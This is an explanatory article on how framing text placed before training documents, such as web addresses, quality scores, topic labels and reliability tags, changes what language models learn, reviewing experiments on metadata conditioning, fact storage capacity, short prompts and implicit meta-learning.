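# How framing text placed before a passage changes what language models learn from it

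## How a passage and the text before it enter training

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts that writing well. Most of the writing comes without a description of what it is. An encyclopedia entry, a forum quarrel and a hoax all reach the model as plain strings of words, distinguished only by their style.

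Before training on a document, developers can put text in front of it, such as the address of the website it came from, a topic, a quality score, a warning that the contents are false, or an instruction. Such text, which describes a passage, gives its source or explains how to take it, is called *framing text*, or a *frame*. A developer may want a model that can describe what conspiracy theorists claim without repeating it as fact, or one that can recognise insecure computer code without writing any. Adding a line at the top of each document would be a very easy way to train such a model. Whether it works depends on how training uses the passage and the line above it.

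### One document, one training step

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, has 128,896 entries (Huang, Li and colleagues, *Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). At every position in a text, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for each entry, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This is *next-token prediction*, and most of what a model can do comes from it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of using what comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

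Suppose a training document consists of a source line, "From a satirical paper, on birds in the postal service", and a short passage, "Norway's geese deliver the post." The training program splits both into tokens and feeds them to the model as one sequence. The model predicts each token using only the tokens before it, so its probabilities for the word after "deliver the" can depend on the source line.

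The program then looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The *loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.36 for 0.70, and about 3.9 for 0.02. The document's loss is the sum of the losses at each position. The program then uses calculus to compute the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers (its *parameters*, or *weights*) changed slightly. A *gradient update* moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

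The gradient at each logit equals the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*). If the next token was "post" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the gradient at its logit is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and the update pushes that logit up with a strength of 0.98. The update also pushes the logits of all the other tokens down, with small strengths that add up to 0.98.

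In practice, each update averages over a batch of many sequences, as many as 16,384 for Step 3.5 Flash. Training then moves on to the next batch, and anything that remains of the document about the geese is a slight shift in the model's weights, not a separate copy.

### Which tokens count, and at what stage

The source line is also made of tokens, so the developer has to decide whether the model should learn to predict them. *Loss masking* means letting the model read certain tokens while leaving them out of the loss. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the source website's domain name and a blank line above each document, and computed the loss on the document alone. They had found in preliminary experiments that training on the domain name tokens slightly hurt later performance.

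StepFun's developers did both in turn. They gave each training text a readable line stating its type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens the model learned to predict this line along with everything else, and after that they masked it. With M for the frame and x for the passage, the two losses are:

full loss = −log p(M) − log p(x | M)

masked loss = −log p(x | M)

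The vertical bar means "given". The developers guessed that the model had already learned to use the labels by the time of the switch, so all further training could focus on the text itself.

A masked frame still affects training. The model's predictions for the passage depend on the frame, so the gradient for "post" also flows back through the positions of the source line and adjusts how the model processes them. But the model isn't trained to produce the frame, so it doesn't learn how common each kind of frame is, which matters once the frame is gone.

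Framing text can enter at several stages of training. *Pretraining* is the long first stage on general text. *Fine-tuning* comes at the end, uses far fewer and more specialised examples, and is part of the *post-training* that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Midtraining* sits between them. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and proposes that it mean any intermediate phase, usually more specialised and shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. For the open model family Olmo 3, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% of the pretraining figure.

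Fine-tuning examples usually consist of a prompt and a response, and developers usually mask the prompt, computing the loss only on the response tokens. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to manage their own context, does this. An instruction added to the prompt during fine-tuning is therefore a masked frame by default, while a web address in pretraining is masked only if the developer chooses.

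### What a label lets a model separate

A hypothetical corpus contains equal amounts of text from a satirical newspaper and an encyclopedia. The question of whether geese deliver the post in Norway comes up repeatedly in both. The answer that follows is "yes" 90% of the time in the newspaper and 10% of the time in the encyclopedia, which contains some errors and vandalism. We assume for now that nothing else in the text reveals the source.

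Suppose half the training documents come from a source that answers a question "yes" 90% of the time, and half from a source that answers "yes" 10% of the time. Without source labels, "yes" and "no" are equally common in training. Each "yes" raises the logit for "yes" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability for that answer, and each "no" lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel when p is 0.5, so the model learns a rate of 50%, which matches neither source. If every document begins with a source label, the changes cancel at 90% under one label and at 10% under the other. The model can then learn both rates, and its average loss on the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

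The general rule is a weighted sum over the possible sources, f, which Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Steerable by Design* to argue for giving models the source as a separate input:

p(x | context) = sum over f of p(x | context, f) × p(f | context)

The first factor is the probability that source f would continue the text in a given way. The second is the probability, given the text so far, that f is the source. For the geese, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

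The style of real text gives clues to its origin. After a paragraph of deadpan absurdity, the weight on satire might be 0.95 even without a label, and the same sum then gives 0.86. A label should therefore add most where style reveals little, as in the opening words of a document or in a hoax that imitates an encyclopedia.

If the label is removed after training, the sum can fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how much weight the model gives each source when no label identifies one. Training on labelled documents with the labels masked gives the model little practice at setting that weight. Gao and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. A model that saw web addresses above every document throughout training scored 28.8% on a set of hard school science questions when tested without addresses, while a model trained on plain text scored 42.7%. They addressed this with a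 *cooldown*, dropping the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model learned to work without them.

Somebody who asks an assistant about Norwegian geese is writing neither satire nor an encyclopedia. The formula also doesn't determine which source's habits the answer will follow, and it isn't obvious that a cooldown would, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Reading and learning

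So far, the frame has changed a prediction made while the frame is in the model's context. This is an effect on *reading*, and it requires no training. For example, pasting a warning above an article in a prompt can produce a more guarded summary. Learning from material in the prompt does not change the model's parameters (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). An effect on *learning* is a difference in the weights, and it shows only later, in other conversations.

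A frame that helps a model predict a passage can reduce how much the model learns from it, because there is less error to correct. In the passage about the geese, again with invented numbers, the model gives "post" a probability of 0.02 without a frame. The source line, which mentions birds and the postal service, raises that probability to 0.70. The push on the logit for "post" is 1 minus the probability, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.30. A different frame could have the opposite effect. For example, a label that marks the passage as sober reference text might make "post" less likely than it was without a frame, which would slightly increase the push.

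Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found an extreme case of earlier text weakening the training signal from a passage. They wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions whose answers depend on them. One item introduces a new arithmetic operation, "addiplication", which takes x and y to (x + y) · y. The larger models they tested answered well with the news in the prompt, but poorly when they had only been fine-tuned on the news and had nothing in the prompt. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model had written about the news closed much of this gap, especially in mathematics and coding. When the researchers put the news item at the start of each of these training examples, the gains almost vanished at every model size. They argue that the model can already predict the answer from the news item before it, so training on the answer changes the model very little. They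 call this contextual shadowing.

Their frame contained the fact the model was supposed to learn. A web address reveals far less, so its effect should be correspondingly smaller. The size of the gradient at the logits also doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained models on statements with different tags and found nearly identical training losses for statements that the models later used to quite different degrees. How the gradient spreads from the logits through the weights depends on the whole context, including the frame, and researchers disagree about the details.

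Krasheninnikov and colleagues informally define a model as *internalising* a statement to the extent that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. In their example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would direct a visitor to Rome when asked the way to the tower. The definition extends naturally to training examples that show a way of behaving, which a model internalises to the extent that it behaves that way itself when the examples are no longer in its context.

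Internalising requires *out-of-context learning*, which means using at test time something from training that does not appear in the prompt. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious chatbots, such as that the company Latent AI makes one called Pangolin, which answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so a reply in German had to draw on the training documents. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the related term "out-of-context reasoning" more broadly, for any conclusion that requires real reasoning, none of whose steps appear in the prompt or the answer. This includes combining two long-familiar facts. Research on framing text needs only the narrower sense.

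In the chatbot experiment, accuracy was about zero when the training set repeated the descriptions in the same words, even in the easier version where the prompt named the chatbot. The models began to succeed only when the training set included paraphrases. Training on a passage may therefore teach a model nothing it can use, whether or not the passage has a frame. We can credit a warning label with keeping a claim out of a model only if the model would have learned the claim from the same passage without the label.

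### Three ways to test for a frame's effect

After training a model on framed passages, an experimenter can ask it the question about the geese in three ways. With the *frame present*, the satirical paper's source line appears above the question, as it did above the passage in training. With the *frame absent*, the question appears alone, as it would in ordinary use. With the *frame altered*, other text replaces the source line: the encyclopedia's label, a reworded version of the original line, the name of an invented publication, or a prompt that only resembles the training documents.

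The frame-absent test comes closest to measuring what a developer usually wants to know, since users will not type the training labels. But a "no" to the plain question has two possible explanations. The model may have learned nothing from the claim, or it may still affirm the claim when a prompt is similar enough to the satirical label. The other two tests help distinguish these cases. A "yes" only under the exact source line suggests that the claim is tied narrowly to that frame. A "yes" under a reworded line as well suggests a wider tie, and a "yes" under every condition suggests that the frame had little effect.

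Gao and colleagues found that the web address in a prompt can change how well a single model answers. On a test of common-sense questions, their model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% under the address of a trivia site and 53.6% under that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive content. Words in a prompt can sway any model, so this difference might not come from training with labels. The researchers therefore also compared a label-trained model with an ordinary one. Across ten tasks, adding addresses that they had made up to suit each task raised the label-trained model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The gap is small, and each model comes from a single training run, but this comparison isolates what training with labels contributed.

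Researchers who have run such tests hold four views of what framing text does. Gao and colleagues hold that source labels help a model sort documents by origin and so learn more from the same amount of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a model can learn which labels mark reliable text, and that it then internalises more of the text under those labels. A more pessimistic view is that models absorb a passage's content regardless of its label, even when the passage is labelled false. Some researchers maintain that placing an instruction to perform an unwanted behaviour before training examples of it can keep the behaviour from spreading to prompts without the instruction.

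## The view that source labels help models sort and store text

Developers first put labels on training text to control what a model would write. In 2019 Nitish Keskar and colleagues introduced CTRL, a language model trained on documents that each began with a "control code", such as the text's source domain. A user could then start a prompt with a code to get text of that kind. Gao and colleagues credit CTRL with starting this line of work, which others continued by using dates, languages, and scores that mark good and bad text as labels.

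A later, stronger claim is that a model trained with source labels learns more from the same amount of text, and so does better even on prompts without labels. The evidence comes partly from invented facts, which researchers can count exactly, and partly from ordinary web pages.

### How many facts a model can store

Nobody knows how many facts a real corpus contains, so it is hard to tell what share of them a model has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. Each person has a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a working city. A program draws these at random from fixed lists, except for the working city, which depends on the employer. It then writes all the details into short biographies with varied wording.

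The unit of measurement is the *bit*, the information in one toss of a fair coin. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Adding up the other attributes in the same way gives about 47.6 bits per person. How much of this a model has learned follows from its loss on the words that state the facts. If it gives the right city a probability of 1/200, it has learned nothing about where the person was born. At a probability of 1/2 it is one bit short of knowing, and at 1 it has learned all 7.6 bits. Leaving aside a similar term for the names, the total for N people is

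bits learned = N × (47.6 − L)

where L is the average loss on one person's facts, measured in bits. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the model's *capacity ratio*. In models of up to half a billion parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li found a peak ratio of about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times.

They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. The useful people supplied one eighth of the training tokens, and the other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so many that the model could learn next to nothing about any of them. Although each useful fact still appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. Longer training restored this capacity slowly, and even after 1,000 presentations it was still 1.3 times lower than after 100 presentations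 without junk. But when the other seven eighths repeatedly described only 1,000 people, capacity for useful facts didn't fall at all. The harm came from the huge number of details the model could not learn, not simply from the useful text's small share of the total.

Finally, Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 presentations, this reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the facts of roughly 2 million people without junk, 100,000 with junk, and 1 million with junk and the token. With 300 presentations, the loss disappeared.

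Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment used a single marker that perfectly separated learnable text from useless text. They liken the marker to the address wikipedia.org at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and their abstract describes the result as one about domain names, but the experiment contained no domain names. A real corpus has many sites, and most contain both kinds of text. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that a model can learn on its own which sources are worth learning from, which is close to the view that models learn which labels to trust.

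### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao and colleagues tested real addresses on real web pages. Their method, MeCo (for "metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts domain names above the documents for the first 90% of training and uses plain text for the last 10%. During this cooldown, the step size of the updates keeps shrinking on the same schedule, and the documents are new, so no page appears both with and without its address.

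For the main comparison they trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They then gave the models ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with five worked examples in each prompt and no address. The model trained with labels averaged 56.7% and the ordinary model 55.7%. To reach 56.7%, an ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens, so the labels matched its average score with 33% less text. The direction was the same for other model sizes and other collections of web text:

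| Model size and training text | Ordinary training | Addresses, then cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half as much text) | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5% | 51.6% |

Every figure comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues ran the last tenth of the ordinary training three times on different text, and the average score varied by only about 0.1 points. But those three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so two independent runs would differ by more. The gain in the main comparison is also uneven across the ten tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 3.3 points on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), but fell on three others. The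 ordinary model's OpenBookQA score fell from 50.2% early in training to 46.0% at the end, so that test isn't a steady measure. The agreement across six pairs of runs is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

Training with addresses did not improve the model's average prediction of new text, though one might expect it to if labels help a model learn more. The label-trained model had a *perplexity* of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary one. Perplexity is the average loss converted into an effective number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens reached 12.9, yet had the same average test score as the label-trained model.

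Training needs only a small amount of plain text. The average was 56.7% when the plain documents were saved for the end, but 50.3% when every document had an address throughout training. Scattering the plain documents throughout training gave a slightly lower average of 56.4%. Doubling the cooldown to 20% made almost no difference (56.8%), and a cooldown of 30% did slightly worse (56.2%).

Gao and colleagues also tested which features of an address help the model. When they replaced each domain name with a random string that was the same for every document from that site, the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore doesn't need to know what "wikipedia" means to benefit, as long as the label shows which documents belong together. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered the average by about half a point, presumably because such groups are too broad. Short topic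 descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did about as well as addresses (56.6%).

They offer two tentative explanations. The model may prioritise documents from useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li suppose, or it may only organise the corpus better, without distinguishing groups of documents by quality. The random strings fit both, since a model could learn that pages under one string are more useful than pages under another.

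After training, the meaning of an address does matter. The invented addresses that raised the label-trained model's average by half a point included factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for a test of social reasoning. Gao and colleagues chose them in advance, without trying alternatives. If the sites didn't exist, the model could only have responded to familiar words in their names, which a random string would lack. The effect was again uneven. Scores rose from 38.5% to 40.1% on TruthfulQA but fell from 75.7% to 74.2% on the easier of two science tests.

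A web address can also change the tone of what a model writes. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each of two models, one trained with addresses and one without, and scored them with a program that detects toxic language. Starting each text with en.wikipedia.org lowered the toxicity of both models' output, and lowered it further for the model trained with addresses.

### Which labels speed up training

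Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, found in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that the kind of label matters. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared three labels: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Nine in ten documents carried a label, and the unlabeled ones were mixed in throughout training.

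Only the address improved results. With five worked examples in the prompt and no label, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for the model trained the ordinary way. It had already matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Training with quality scores gave 46.6%, and training with topic and format labels gave 46.7%. Adding either of these to the address eliminated the gain.

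MeCo's two-stage cooldown schedule also scored 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. Fan and colleagues suggest that they may have failed to reproduce MeCo's result because they used different data, models and testing software. Their model trained with addresses did improve, so the failure is evidence against the two-stage schedule more than against addresses. Gao and colleagues had found the two-stage schedule slightly better than mixing plain documents throughout training, but the differences are so small that neither ranking is reliable.

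*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, tested whether the unsuccessful labels had been too coarse. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3 or more out of 5, so a whole-number quality score sorts them into only three groups. The follow-up used scores with one more digit and replaced the 576 fixed categories with free descriptions written by a language model. The average rose from 46.6% to 47.3% for quality and from 46.7% to 47.3% for topic and format. Addresses remained best at 47.7%. The two 47.3% figures and the 47.7% figure are each averaged over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this field. The results also remove an apparent conflict with MeCo, because the topics that had worked there were free descriptions too.

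The follow-up also tested parts of the address separately. The opening "https://" alone gave 46.6%, no better than no label, although it received much of the model's attention when the model processed a document. The domain name alone gave 47.2%, the rest of the address 46.9%, and the whole address 47.7%. The domain tends to indicate format and quality, and the rest the topic, so the two seem to complement each other.

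The end of an address often summarizes the page. The word "metadata" appears early in the page at en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata, so a model can lower its loss by copying the word from the address. Fan and colleagues think this explains why training loss falls visibly faster with full addresses than with other helpful labels. Such copying is a milder form of the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found, in which an easier prediction leaves less to learn. A lower training loss is therefore poor evidence that a label improved learning, and tests without labels are more reliable.

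Two further results complicate the idea that labels work by supplying information. The address and the fine-grained quality score each helped on their own, but a model that received both learned faster only at first and ended up about level with ordinary training. The researchers also put the same five meaningless tokens in front of nearly every document, which gave the model no information about any particular one. The average still rose to 47.1%, a gain about two fifths as large as the one from addresses. The model used the tokens differently for documents of different quality, so Fan and colleagues conclude that it used them to do some sorting of its own.

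### Why short prompts can lose the benefit

All of these gains came from tests with five worked examples in the prompt. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi asked the questions without examples, the address-trained model averaged 46.9% and the ordinary model 46.7%. Most people who use a model don't begin with five worked examples, so it matters why the gain nearly disappears without them.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the question with artificial languages, in which the true source of every text is known. They generated each text from a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. A much smaller example starts with the symbols A B. Rulebook 1 turns A into 0 0 and B into 0 1, which produces 0001. Rulebook 2 turns A into 0 1 1 and B into 1 0, which produces 01110.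 Both texts start with 0, so a reader can't tell which rulebook is in use until the second symbol.

The real grammar has five rounds of replacement, with random choices within each rulebook. Each round uses one of two rulebooks, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each representing a different source. A label names the rulebooks used in the first zero, one, three or five rounds. Half the training texts carried the label and half had blanks in its place, while all the test texts had blanks. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a text, let it write the rest, and counted the result as correct if the rules could have produced the whole text.

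| Rounds named in the training label | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Partial labels added two to seven points with long prompts, but detailed labels severely hurt results when the prompt was five symbols long. The complete label did not clearly help at any prompt length. Its one small lead, at 25 symbols, is within the variation between measurements.

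Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same weighted sum that described the geese, which combines an estimate of the source with predictions of how text from each source continues. Labels in training make it easier to learn how each source continues, because the model doesn't have to infer the source at the same time, but they also give it less practice at inferring the source. The better predictions therefore help when a long prompt makes the source easy to infer, but not when a short prompt leaves the model with a poor estimate.

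They checked the explanation by training simple classifiers to read the correct label from the models' internal activity. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three-round or five-round labels, but notably better on the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap had mostly closed.

One measurement from the same experiments fits this explanation less well. If a label-trained model guesses the source badly at the start of a text, its predictions there should be worse. But after five symbols the two models had almost the same loss, 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with full labels, even though the first completed 81% of such texts correctly and the second completed none. The label-trained model may fail only when it has to continue from its own output and small mistakes accumulate, but the experiments don't establish this.

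Results on artificial grammars may also not hold for English, because a real question of a dozen words gives far more evidence of its likely source than five symbols of an artificial language do. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi still take their result as confirmation because, they argue, worked examples show the model what kind of text it is reading. If they are right, MeCo's main scores, which also relied on five examples, may overstate what a user would gain on a single short question.

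Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that contain more information than the model could infer from a typical prompt. This advice and the finding that finer labels work better than coarse ones can both be right, because the finer labels did well with long prompts.

A label can also go after the text, where the model has to predict it from what it has just read. A model given the label first can skip that inference. *Beyond URLs* tested this placement with each kind of label, this time including the label in the loss. Free descriptions of topic and format did best, at 47.3%, followed by whole-number quality scores at 47.1%. The best of these models needed 80 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, a smaller reduction than addresses at the front had produced. If Higuchi and colleagues are right, models trained with labels at the end should do better on short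 prompts than those trained with labels at the front. Comparing them on questions without worked examples would test that.

More detail did not always help in this position. Two-digit quality scores had helped when placed before the text, but gave only 46.8% after it. The model learned to predict them very accurately, but its internal activity carried less information about the topic than that of the model with whole-number scores. Fan and colleagues suspect that the two-digit model specialised too much in predicting the scores.

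### When the label stays in the prompt

Labels that do nothing for a model's unlabelled answers can still give a user control over it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi showed this with their topic and format labels, which had not sped up training at all. They had the model compute its scores for the next token twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

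Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled answer, and larger values push the text further towards the label. With a label for a personal fashion blog and γ at 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". In another test, GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 medical prompts out of 10. A label for a health article, with γ at 1.5, raised the label-trained model's average from 8.0 to 9.1 but barely changed the ordinary model's. The label-trained model had clearly learned what the labels meant, and this changed how it responded to labelled prompts, but it had not helped the model learn more from the documents themselves.

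Some questions have no single right answer without more context, which a label can supply. For example, the answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" depends on the country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained 33 models of up to 1 billion parameters, and two more with 3 billion, on English-language news from four continents. They trained some models with the web address, country and continent above each article, and others on the articles alone. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, changing only the country and continent given in the prompt, and counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

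The models trained with labels switched more often, in 7.8% of cases against 6.0% at 1 billion parameters, and in 24.1% against 21.4% at 3 billion. Both kinds of model received the location in the prompt, so training with labels accounts for this modest difference, allowing for chance variation between single runs. Tripling the size of the model had a far larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues also report gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points in plain accuracy on the same questions, but in that comparison only the label-trained models were given the location, so those gains combine the effects of training and a more informative prompt.

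They also measured how well models trained on news from a single continent predicted new articles from that continent. Perplexity was lowest with labels in both training and testing. Labels at only one stage gave results between those with labels at both and at neither, and labels in testing seemed to matter more than labels in training.

The web address alone supplied most of the geographic information, through endings such as ".jp" and the names of local outlets, and adding the country and continent changed little. Models trained without text from one continent predicted its news worse, even when they had labels. An earlier version of the study, *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (2026), reached the same two conclusions from 31 models.

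### Labels in a large released model

The largest model in any of these experiments has 8 billion parameters, but StepFun used labels at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. The developers trained the model to predict its label lines for a little over a fifth of those tokens, then masked the lines.

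The switch makes sense given the smaller experiments. Masking the labels avoids the slight harm that Gao and colleagues saw from predicting them, while the early period of prediction still lets the model learn how common each kind of text is. Predicting the labels doesn't teach the model to infer them from the text, because each label comes before its text.

StepFun's model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It outscored DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Base, which has about three times as many parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li would predict that a model trained on labelled text stores facts unusually compactly. But the two models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't show how much of the result, if any, came from the labels.

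## The view that models learn which labels to trust

Besides using labels to sort text, a model could learn which labels mark statements worth knowing, and then learn more from the text under those labels. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested something like this after a single marker token helped a model learn useful biographies despite the junk text around them. But their marker distinguished learnable text from unlearnable text. A harder case is two sources that are equally easy to learn and differ only in whether their statements agree with the rest of the training text.

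Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia page and a 4chan post that each explain what an unfamiliar word means. A human reader would probably trust the Wikipedia page more. The researchers asked whether ordinary next-token training teaches a model to do the same when nobody tells it which source is more reliable.

### Two tags with different track records

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built their test from a database of facts about 4,000 famous people. They used six facts about each person: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They turned these into questions and answers, and replaced each person's name with a random string, or *alias*. For example, if Cleopatra's alias is "xyz", one training text reads "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". They gave older dates only to the century or decade, because an exact birthday could reveal the person's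 identity.

A second kind of text, the *definition*, links an alias to a name. It consists of a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The experiment uses two main tags, both random strings of six characters, so neither means anything to the model at first. Every definition and question is a separate training document, and the questions never contain a tag.

Training has two stages. The first covers 70% of the people and gives each tag a track record. Definitions under the *reliable tag* always fit the answers to the questions about that alias, and definitions under the *unreliable tag* never do. In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions, with new aliases for new people. Four aliases illustrate the main conditions:

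| Alias | Stage | Tag | Name in the definition | Answers about the alias in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | First | Reliable | Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| abc | First | Unreliable | Socrates | Do not fit Socrates |
| bgn | Second | Reliable | Darwin | None |
| qwe | Second | Unreliable | Curie | None |

In the first stage, the definition of xyz helps the model. If the model has learned that xyz is Cleopatra, it can use what it already knows about her to predict that xyz was a queen, which lowers its loss. The definition of abc as Socrates doesn't help, because in the training answers abc lived in the United Kingdom, and Socrates did not. A difference between the two tags at this stage would not be surprising, since the training answers support one definition and contradict the other.

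The second-stage training text contains no questions about these aliases, so no answers support or contradict either definition, and treating the tags differently doesn't lower the training loss. The two definitions have the same form, and the researchers score both as if they were true, so the right occupation for qwe is Curie's. The test question, "What did qwe do?", doesn't contain a tag, so the model can't be responding to a label in the prompt. If it still answers correctly about bgn more often than about qwe, then training on the two definitions had different effects, and the cause must be what the model learned about the tags in the first stage.

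Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this difference in Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They call it *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because the training procedure wasn't designed to produce it. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags, aliases and division of the people into groups, so the result doesn't depend on any one string. They describe the differences as small but significant.

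The gap between the tags was wider on questions that asked for the name directly ("What is the name of xyz?"), although the model answered fewer of them correctly overall. Training never included this kind of question, so the model had learned more than a habit of answering questions about dates and occupations.

The model may simply have learned to read one tag as "is" and the other as "isn't". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description insightful but don't think it would have predicted their result. Even if it is right, the tag in front of a new sentence still changes what the model can do later, when neither is present. The researchers also looked for a mechanism by measuring gradients and internal activity, but didn't find a conclusive one.

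The model still learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition. It had learned some of the false link between abc and Socrates, even though the training answers contradicted it.

### A tag with no track record

The second stage also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen before. On direct questions about names, the model did best with definitions under the new tag, second best with the reliable tag and worst with the unreliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done better with that tag than with the new one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result.

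The order changed when they trained on the data from both stages together, and the model made more use of definitions under the reliable tag than under the new one. This experiment is less clean because the model learns the tags' track records and the new definitions at the same time, so the two could interact. But it is closer to pretraining, where evidence about a source is mixed with new statements from that source. In both versions, the model makes less use of definitions under a tag with a bad record. The results differ on whether a good record is better than none, which matters to a developer who wants to add a label of approval to trustworthy documents.

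### What the effect depends on

No real source is always right or always wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the definitions under each tag were correct. At a reliability of 95%, 19 of every 20 definitions under the reliable tag fit the answers, compared with 1 in 20 under the unreliable tag. The model treated the tags more differently as the difference in their reliability grew. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them the same and relied only on whether each definition fit the answers.

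At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true definitions under the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. A model can therefore learn the occasional mistakes of a source that is usually right.

The track record also measures agreement with other training text rather than truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust a conspiracy theory or a common misunderstanding if enough other documents seem to support it.

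Word order had a large effect. The standard order was tag, alias, name, and on the direct questions the tags made a difference only when the name came last. Part of the reason is the *reversal curse*, a known weakness of language models in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model that has seen only "Cleopatra xyz" therefore has trouble recalling Cleopatra when given xyz, whatever the tag.

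Putting the alias first, then the name, then the tag avoids this problem, but the tag then comes after the statement. With that order, the effect disappeared on the direct questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. This fits how training works, since a tag at the end can't change how the model predicts the name. It is also some evidence that developers should put source labels before documents.

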